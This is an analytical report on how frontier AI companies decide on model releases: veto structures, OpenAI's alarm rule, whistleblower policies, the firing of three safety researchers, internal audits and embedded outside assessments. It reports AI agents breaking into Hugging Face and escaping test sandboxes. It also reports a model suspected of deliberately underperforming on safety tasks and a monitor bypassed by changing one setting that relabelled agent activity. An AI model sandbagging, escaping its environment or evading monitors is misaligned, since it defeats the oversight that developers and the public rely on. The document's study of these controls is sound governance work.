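Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can block a release directly only when a Risk Report needs its approval, which happens when the company relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' models. Otherwise, the Trust must act through the directors it elects, who could instruct the CEO to hold a model back or, in the extreme case, replace the CEO. This would probably take longer than a launch. Brian Israel, speaking as Anthropic's general counsel in 2024, said that directors chosen by the Trust still owe duties to stockholders, and he was confident that a sudden dismissal like Sam Altman's from OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. He may have overstated the constraint, since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and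 its directors can weigh the public interest against profit. However, a large enough majority of investors can amend the Trust's powers.

Inside the company, the Responsible Scaling Officer may have more power to stop a release than the Trust. The officer and the CEO decide together whether to approve a Risk Report, so on a plain reading either of them could block it by refusing. How effective this power is depends on what would happen to an officer who used it, and Anthropic's policy does not protect the officer from removal.

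| Who | Strongest disclosed power over a release | Who could set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise against it | CEO or designee |
| OpenAI's CEO or designee | Withhold approval | Board |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Withhold approval, or halt the release | Possibly the nonprofit's board, by changing the committee's authority |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Withhold approval of a Risk Report | Not disclosed |
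| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Withhold approval of a Risk Report, in one case | Investors, by amending the Trust's powers |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Withhold approval | Not disclosed |
| Deciding executives at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon (2025 frameworks) | Withhold approval | Not disclosed |

Everyone who can stop a release at these companies is a senior executive, a director or a trustee, with the possible exception of members of Google DeepMind's forum, whose membership is not public. None of the companies has disclosed a rule that lets the people who run the tests stop a release.

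### The argument over vetoes

When OpenAI's framework first appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, objected that its decision structure had no veto points. Leadership could decide either to proceed or to halt, and the board could reverse either decision, so someone who thought a model was dangerous had no more power to stop it than someone who thought it was safe had to get it approved.

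He would have required the team that ran the tests, the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board all to agree before a risky deployment or before development continued past a checkpoint. He would have left reasonable judgment calls to leadership so that not every disagreement became a veto. He also proposed giving each party a button that would halt work in an emergency until everyone had time to think. He cited as a precedent the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers could advise against the launch but not prevent it, and the managers who decided were under political pressure.

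Mowshowitz welcomed the board's power to overrule because it gave directors an option short of firing the CEO, but he wondered whether they would hear about decisions in time and feel able to intervene. The 2025 terms address part of his objection, since the committee can halt a release but cannot force one. However, they give this veto to directors, who are far removed from the people who see the test results first.

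A good objection to giving staff vetoes is that it would affect who gets the jobs. One commenter raised this in response to a proposal to give a veto each to the chair of the Safety Advisory Group and the head of the preparedness team. A CEO who has to live with a veto has a reason to appoint someone unlikely to use it, but might accept a more cautious or more knowledgeable person in a post that can only advise. That adviser may do more good by spotting problems and arguing about them than a veto holder who doesn't notice any.

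This reply is strongest when whoever decides on the release also makes the appointment, as at OpenAI, where leadership picks the whole Safety Advisory Group. It would be much weaker if the board chose the veto holder, although directors may know the candidates less well.

### What a veto does to the error rates

Suppose three reviewers judge each model independently. Each objects to 60% of the models that are unfit for release and 10% of those that are fit.

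If any one of them can block a release, an unfit model gets through only when all three miss the problem. Each misses it 40% of the time, so the share they stop is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, or 93.6%.

A fit model gets through only if none of them objects, so they wrongly stop

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1%.

If all three have to object to stop a release, they stop 0.6³ = 21.6% of unfit models and 0.1³ = 0.1% of fit ones. A majority rule stops more of both, but fewer than a rule that lets any one of them stop a release.

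| Objections needed to stop a model | Unfit models stopped | Fit models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| Two | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| Three | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Which rule is best depends on how common unfit models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 10 of every 100 models are unfit. Letting any one reviewer block a release would stop about 3 more unfit models than majority rule would, but also about 22 more fit ones. That is worthwhile if releasing an unfit model is at least eight times as bad as wrongly stopping a fit one. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the ratio is surely much higher. Wrongly stopping a model usually only delays it while staff run more tests, which also favors letting any reviewer block.

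The calculation assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they all read the same report. Suppose that in 30% of unfit models, the problem never makes it into the report, so nobody can catch it. To keep the individual average at 60%, each reviewer must catch six-sevenths of the problems that the report does contain. Letting any one of them block now stops

0.7 × (1 − (1/7)³) = 0.698, or 69.8%,

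instead of 93.6%. Adding a fourth or a fortieth reviewer could never raise this above 70%. In the extreme case, where the three always reach the same verdict, they perform like one reviewer under every rule.

Reviewers probably share much of their information. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works from reports that staff compile, and the directors rely on management for most of what they learn. The framework lets the group ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence it has received. An expert who sees only that evidence can catch a bad inference but may not notice a missing test.

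Shared incentives can cause a different problem by making every reviewer more reluctant to object. Suppose all three reviewers would suffer from a delayed launch, and each now objects to only 30% of unfit models and 3% of fit ones. If any one of them could block a release, they would stop 65.7% of the unfit models and 8.7% of the fit ones. The low rate of false alarms might look like good judgment. If blocking required all three to object, they would stop fewer than 3% of the unfit models.

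The same arithmetic can test the argument about appointments. If three advisers each catch 60% of unfit models, at least one of them will object to 93.6% of those models. If the CEO acts on half of these warnings, the company stops 46.8%. Three veto holders would match that even if each caught only 19%, so appointments would have to get much worse before vetoes did harm. But if the CEO already acted on nine warnings in ten, each veto holder would have to catch 46% to match the advisers, and a fairly small drop in the quality of appointments would cancel the benefit. Vetoes therefore seem most useful where leaders ignore advice, but those leaders are also the most likely to fill the posts with people who won't object.

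### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its strongest power and dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". He returned within days, after a staff revolt and pressure from powerful backers including Microsoft, as International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* recounts.

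Nobody had the formal authority to overrule OpenAI's board. But the directors failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. A board can do little with a company whose staff refuse to work for it, so in practice OpenAI's employees and investors had something close to a veto.

The episode is an imperfect guide to what would happen if the board stopped a release. The dismissal was not a decision about a particular model, and delaying a product is a much smaller step than removing a popular CEO. Staff might well accept a delay if the directors gave a specific reason, which the board largely failed to do for the dismissal in 2023. Some OpenAI employees would probably welcome a delay.

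But the aftermath could discourage later directors from testing this. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reported that Altman's allies had since filled the board and that the inquiry into the allegations against him produced no written report. A director considering a confrontation today would have little official record of what the earlier board had found, and would know that most of its members lost their seats.

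### GPT-4 in India

The second test concerns a required approval. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and partner, has described the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they set up in 2021. When a model crossed certain capability thresholds, the board was to review it before its first release or before either company built it into a product. The companies used this process for GPT-4.

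Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in court in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*). Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent because OpenAI needed processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful.

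Microsoft ran the test without clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 but later confirmed it. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. It is less clear how much OpenAI's executives knew at the time. Hagey blames Altman for not telling the board, whereas Madhyamam reports that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership.

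The Deployment Safety Board had the formal power to stop the test by withholding approval, but Microsoft already had the model and could run it, so the test went ahead without approval. A developer could make it technically impossible to proceed without approval, for instance by configuring its deployment system to block a model until the reviewers had signed off with their own credentials. None of the companies' published frameworks describes such a control.

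The failure in this case also kept OpenAI's directors from using their power to demand that the test stop, because they did not know about it. In winter 2022, Altman also told them that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Directors who hear about approvals only from the person seeking them cannot easily tell when one is missing.

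### Whether anyone has refused

The best evidence that a disclosed body has held up a release comes from Kolter, who testified on May 12, 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him saying that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also testified that the committee's questions or requests for data before a final review had caused delays many other times, and that it had met no pushback.

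The two formal delays in Kolter's account undercut a criticism from the time of the restructuring. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The delays are some evidence that it has, though Kolter's account omits which models were affected and what worried the committee. Because the company accepted the committee's requests, the delays also don't show what would happen if it resisted.

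None of the bodies that developers have disclosed is publicly known to have refused a release outright. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public, but there is no sign that one part of the company blocked another from launching it. The Deployment Safety Board had not approved two of the GPT-4 enhancements, but it may have rejected them or simply not finished reviewing them. The clearest interventions came from the US government, which had Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 suspended in June 2026. Semafor reported that the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit its next release.

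A public record without refusals is hard to interpret. The reviewers may have no real power, or they may seldom need to refuse because staff fix the problems they expect reviewers to raise, or wait to ask until they are confident of approval. The informal delays that Kolter described point somewhat towards the second explanation, at least for OpenAI's launches. Details of what changed in a model between the committee's request and its consent would be much better evidence, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used its authority.

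## How an objection or an alarm reaches someone who can act

The directors and executives who can hold back a model depend on others to tell them when something is wrong. Sometimes the warning is an alarm during a training run or test, which has to reach someone within minutes because the model may already be doing damage. At other times it is an objection, for example from an engineer who thinks the evidence for a release is weak. Colleagues can debate an objection for weeks, but the person who raises it may have to contradict a boss.

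### Half an hour to explain an alarm

OpenAI described its rule for alarms in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its monitoring system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging suspicious activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

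If the second half-hour target starts when the page goes out, a model could carry on for an hour after the first flag even if everyone meets their targets. OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to find a hole in its sandbox.

The rule favours stopping. Anyone who wants the run to continue has to explain the alarm, while nobody has to prove that the model has done anything wrong. This makes sense when a missed breach costs far more than a needless pause. Suppose it costs 100 times as much, and p is the probability that the alarm is real. Pausing is then the better choice whenever

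100p > 1 − p,

which is true for any p above about 1%. Half an hour of investigation will often leave more doubt than that.

The rule also gives people close to the evidence a role in the decision. OpenAI has not disclosed any power for its safety staff to stop a launch, but it expects them to help stop a run and mentions no executive who has to agree first.

The rule's wording, "expected to pause", is weaker than "must pause", and OpenAI does not explain what happens if the three teams disagree. The research team may have spent months preparing the run and be reluctant to pause it. Frequent false alarms would also weaken the rule. Staff who have dismissed 50 alarms may be quick to dismiss the next one, and someone may be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which would reduce the number of pauses without breaking the rule.

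Anthropic also has a fast channel. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alerting and response system that staff can use for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services. That sounds more like customer misuse than a model misbehaving in a test cluster.

### Whether any release decision has the same default

A release gate holds a model back until someone approves it, but approval can come while doubts remain. If the Safety Advisory Group is still unsure about a model's safeguards, it can ask for more tests, but OpenAI's leadership can launch the model anyway. By contrast, if staff are still unsure about an alarm after half an hour, the run should stop.

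OpenAI came closest to the alarm rule in August, when an unresolved doubt about Astra's cyber capability was enough to slow the model's development, the company told Axios. But the September launch still depended on leadership's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI's promise to accept no loss of monitoring beyond an unstated limit also resembles the alarm rule. At Astra's launch event, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said of reaching the limit, "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence." The AI publication Transformer questioned why Astra had not already reached that limit. The promise concerns training more capable models, so it might not delay the release of a finished one.

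In version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. That freedom is useful, but someone has to persuade the company to use it, whereas under OpenAI's alarm rule someone has to justify continuing.

No developer could apply the alarm rule unchanged to releases, because nobody can conclusively establish that a large model is safe, and so nothing would ever launch. An alarm is also a specific event that staff can often trace to a cause, whereas doubts about a model are usually more diffuse. A narrower rule could work, though. For instance, if an evaluation team member reported in writing that a model might have crossed a capability threshold, the launch could wait until the Safety Advisory Group had answered in writing. The delay would usually be a few days.

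### Reporting a broken rule at Anthropic

Anthropic's formal channel for staff concerns about its safety rules is its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. The company issued an updated version to staff in February 2026 and published it on March 24.

To use Anthropic's reporting channel, an employee first has to identify a suspected breach of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, stresses that the policy governing the channel is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles breaches of the law and other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote its summary. Anthropic wrote the channel's policy for employees and board members, but research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use the channel.

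Someone who is uneasy but can't point to a broken rule can use a less formal channel, a general forum where staff share concerns and suggest safety improvements. Asking there carries less risk of accusing a colleague unfairly, but Anthropic does not describe anyone as having a duty to investigate what staff post.

A formal report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The reporter can withhold their name by using NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, but the content of the report may still reveal who wrote it. If only five people saw a particular test result, the officer can probably guess which of them objected to how a colleague had described it.

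Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, Anthropic explained whom its whistleblowing policy covers, how its technology keeps reports confidential, and what protection applies to people who report outside the company.

The officer who receives complaints also approves Risk Reports together with the CEO, so a complaint that Anthropic accepted a weak Risk Report would reach one of the two people who accepted it. Anthropic anticipated part of this problem in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required a way to send a report to one or more directors if it concerned the officer's own conduct. That version also required the officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases. An employee who objects to a joint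 decision still has to work out whether the complaint is about the officer's conduct or just the company's judgment.

The policy's scope is probably a bigger limitation. An engineer may accept that everyone followed the rules but still think the model is too dangerous to release. That is the objection that matters most at a gate, but it isn't an allegation of noncompliance.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclose

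OpenAI's reporting policy suits that engineer better. The current version separates "AI Safety Concerns" from "Potential Misconduct" and has a procedure for each, so an employee can raise a safety concern without presenting it as misconduct. The October 2024 version (OpenAI, 2024) had a section on the responsibility to speak up about misconduct in particular.

In April 2024, OpenAI opened an Integrity Line, available 24 hours a day, for staff who don't want to use the ordinary channels. They can use it to raise concerns anonymously. The company prohibits retaliation and recognises a right to report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office.

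Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), a German whistleblower organisation, traces OpenAI's decision to first publish its Raising Concerns Policy to pressure from revelations about highly restrictive clauses that had kept people from criticising the company. AIWI later reviewed the 2024 text with outside experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the revised version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, noted that the revision followed similar steps by Anthropic and could push other companies to do the same. AIWI's praise is for the policy's text, which is only modest evidence of how managers treat the people who rely on it.

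Google DeepMind and Meta had not published whistleblowing policies by July 2025, when Whistleblower-Netzwerk backed a campaign asking frontier developers to do so. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) gave responses from OpenAI, xAI, the Chinese developer Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta. xAI and Anthropic said they had policies that were not public at the time, and Z.ai preferred not to answer. Without a published policy, outsiders can't tell whether an engineer's objection to a release would go to a lawyer, a safety executive or the manager whose product is awaiting release, even if the company has a good private system.

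### Which staff and which risks California's law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has protected some of these employees since January 1, 2026. It covers staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A member of an evaluation team would normally qualify. A product engineer who happened to see an alarming result might not, and a contractor would not.

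The law protects employees who disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

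The protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and colleagues with the same kind of job who have authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these disclosures. The person who reports gets a monthly update on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports and the responses at least once a quarter, although a report does not have to go to any of them accused in it. A quarterly summary would arrive too late for most release decisions. Google and Meta have enough revenue for this duty to apply if they train models at the scale the Act covers, regardless of what they publish about their policies.

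If a case reaches court, the employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same step anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is hard for an employer to meet, but it applies only to disclosures that the Act protects. An employee who thinks the company should wait because a model is harder to monitor than its predecessor may not be describing a "specific and substantial danger".

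### Public criticism of Astra

Some OpenAI researchers held roughly that view in September. Astra's written reasoning revealed less to monitors than its predecessor's. Tomek Korbak, who worked on this problem at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that monitoring had "no good substitute now". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked. Transformer quoted both in an article that called the launch irresponsible but welcomed the fact that OpenAI's employees could speak so candidly.

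Their criticism does not show that a warning failed to reach the people in charge, since OpenAI had weighed the loss of monitorability before it launched Astra. Korbak was worried about a trend and was not asking for this launch to stop. Williams's suspicion is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI acknowledged that it would probably miss covert underperformance. OpenAI launched the finished model with that suspicion unresolved, although it would have stopped a training run over an alarm that staff couldn't conclusively explain.

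Staff have also objected together. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni point out in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signers were at OpenAI. A company can't easily single out one of 394 signers, but a general letter does little to settle whether a particular model should stay in secure development.

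### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two safety colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three were accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). A week later, they published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied wrongdoing in the letter and in posts on X.

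| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee reports hearing from OpenAI | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Monitoring of models' reasoning; technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Mikita Balesni | Alignment evaluations and monitoring; part of the Hugging Face investigation | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared it, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents |
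| Jasmine Wang | Co-leader of the safety cases programme | Access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes |

Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three researchers deny leaking information about Astra's monitorability to The Information, a technology news site. They argue that the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits on models that are hard to monitor.

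OpenAI's account is very different. On October 9, it wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Two days earlier, an unnamed research leader had told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors and preserving monitorability. The leader also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

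Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but had not disclosed specific reasons for the dismissals or linked them to communication with METR. However, OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

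Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel investigation. But OpenAI could give the three employees a written explanation without publishing it. Korbak says it gave him nothing in writing, which makes the company's account hard to test and leaves colleagues unsure which conduct to avoid. Wang's account, if accurate, is also troubling, because dismissing someone over a mistake she reported within minutes would teach other employees to keep quiet about theirs.

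None of the protections described above clearly covers what Korbak says he did. He was talking to METR as part of his job, not filing a report under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns. METR is not a protected recipient under the California law either. Anything the researchers told their managers about a catastrophic danger might be protected, but the researchers would have to show that it contributed to the dismissals.

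The three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They had an obvious interest in making this argument, and other employees had criticised Astra openly just a month earlier. Still, fear could weaken both ways of raising a warning. OpenAI's alarm rule depends on staff who will pause an expensive run even when they are unsure, and people who feel insecure in their jobs may decide too quickly that an alarm is false.

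Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the dismissals show how far AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers by the end of October. The researchers had asked, more specifically, for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. With such rules, Korbak could have checked before he spoke to METR whether OpenAI allowed him to share a particular fact.

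## Who checks that the rules were followed

The METR staff Korbak dealt with were outsiders checking on OpenAI. A developer can also review its own conduct or employ auditors who report to its board. Some governments require reports.

A check can cover any of three things. The simplest is whether people followed the procedure, for instance whether staff ran the tests on time and the right officers approved the result. It is harder to establish whether the evidence supports the conclusion, because a company can hold every required meeting and still approve a model on weak tests. The third is whether the safeguards work, which usually requires someone to try to defeat them.

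A good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others. A review of OpenAI's paperwork in June 2026 might have found that the company had followed every rule, but a month later its models broke into Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's review of itself

In October 2024, Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the policy's first year. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, arguably without the policy change this required. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, staff had not designed the evaluations to establish a sixfold safety buffer, a margin for how much further a model could scale before becoming dangerous.

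The late evaluations and the replaced tasks were procedural lapses. The other two matter more because they weaken the evidence. Without the buffer, for example, Anthropic could not be confident that the next model would still be below the threshold. None of the items on the list concerns whether a safeguard worked.

Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, and then changed several of the rules. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months and clarified the wording about tasks. It also acknowledged that its techniques could not yet support confident predictions about the buffer. The changes may have been sensible, since a rushed evaluation is worth little, but Anthropic was judging its own lapses and rewriting rules it had failed to follow.

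The list is probably honest, since a company that only wanted to look good would have left out a three-day delay. But it can include only what staff noticed, and Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

### The case for internal auditors

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a remedy that other industries already use, a team that evaluates whether the company's risk management works. The team is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors. Usually, the people who make a product manage its risks, specialists support and challenge them, and the auditors check both groups.

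OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles the specialists because it examines the evidence but answers to the CEO. Schuett found no public sign that leading AI developers had anyone in the auditors' position. Microsoft has since made its framework subject to internal audit.

Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company takes its safety framework seriously. Schuett worries that a pause would be extremely costly, which gives everyone involved a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. They might then comply only superficially. An auditor could ask who chose the tests, what those tests left out, and whether the people who built the model also interpreted the test results.

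An auditor might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2022, when they relied on Sam Altman to tell them which GPT-4 enhancements the company's joint board with Microsoft had approved. With access to the joint board's records, the auditor could have compared them with what he said.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide internal audits into audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of governance, which includes release gates, escalation and override powers. They expect governance audits to be the cheapest and to stay valid longest, because a company changes its decision rights less often than its models. Model audits go out of date quickly, need scarce experts and can delay a release.

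Governance audits are the obvious place to start, but they mostly check whether a developer followed its procedures. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's leadership received the Safety Advisory Group's advice before a launch without being able to tell whether the advice was good. Judging the evidence takes technical skill, and Schuett sees few candidates who know both AI and auditing.

Internal auditors are still employees, and Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. This is one reason to bring in outsiders as well.

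### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports set out an argument that its models are acceptably safe, so an outside reader is well placed to judge whether the evidence supports that conclusion. The reader learns less about procedure, and knows only what the report describes about the safeguards.

Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, though the company still proposes them. A company that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones, and the trustees have less reason to accept that because they have no financial stake in Anthropic.

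"Request" is also weaker than "require". Anthropic's summary of the change does not explain whether the company could decline a request, or when it must obtain a review without one from the Trust. If a review depends on a request, the trustees have to suspect a problem before they can have it investigated. The regular briefings Anthropic introduced at the same time should help, although Anthropic itself gives them.

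Risk Reports follow their own schedule, so a critical review may arrive long after the relevant gate. It could still lead Anthropic to add safeguards or withdraw a model.

### From testing models to examining companies

Most outside testing has examined only the model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions before deployment, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of abilities such as deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. These tests can strengthen or weaken the evidence about a model, but they cannot show whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the controls and norms around a model as on the model itself.

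METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the companies themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of any public release.

In March 2026 METR placed one of its staff inside Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer, meaning one in which outsiders get employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. The METR evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. One was that the system monitored only activity it labelled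 as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so changing a single setting altered the label and let an agent's activity bypass the monitor.

METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A procedural check would probably have missed it, since the company had a monitor running. Later incidents also came from gaps between the intended safeguards and the actual ones. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which models reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The press reported a similar case at Meta in August.

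METR's next visit came after the Hugging Face incident. With Redwood Research, it spent six days at OpenAI in July and August studying how the agents had behaved. The plan had been for two days, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so that the investigators could resolve problems in early drafts. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

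### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot.

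| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement | METR sets its own priorities within the selected run |
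| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; a public report |

These assignments concern the evidence and the safeguards. METR, for example, will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. This is worthwhile because tests can miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a deliberately reward-seeking model, even though the model readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

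None of the four announced assignments centres on whether OpenAI followed its own approval procedure. An assessor may learn that a monitor misses certain behaviour without learning who approved the model for staff use or what the approvers had read. Charnock and colleagues list documents that an assessor could request, including deployment decision records, board minutes and information on how a developer judges a model safe for internal use. Such records would help show who OpenAI means by "we", the word it repeatedly uses when describing decisions made before a launch.

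#### Access and conversations with staff

OpenAI gives its assessors a secure workplace on its premises. Charnock and colleagues favour this arrangement because a developer can show more sensitive material on its own devices than it could safely send over the internet. Assessors on site can also follow up an unexpected finding more easily.

They recommend that assessors get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers, and that the developer refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it should share. The pilot is more restrictive. Transluce will be able to use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read safety case documentation, selected evaluations and many transcripts of past runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.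 It will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see the limits of the assessment.

Apollo Research is in a similar position. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work on training, evaluations and internal deployment under "scoped rules of access". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (December 4, 2026) quoted Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the scope stays that narrow, Apollo will struggle to support a general conclusion about whether OpenAI's models subvert their developer.

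Assessors' access to staff is the other weak point. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

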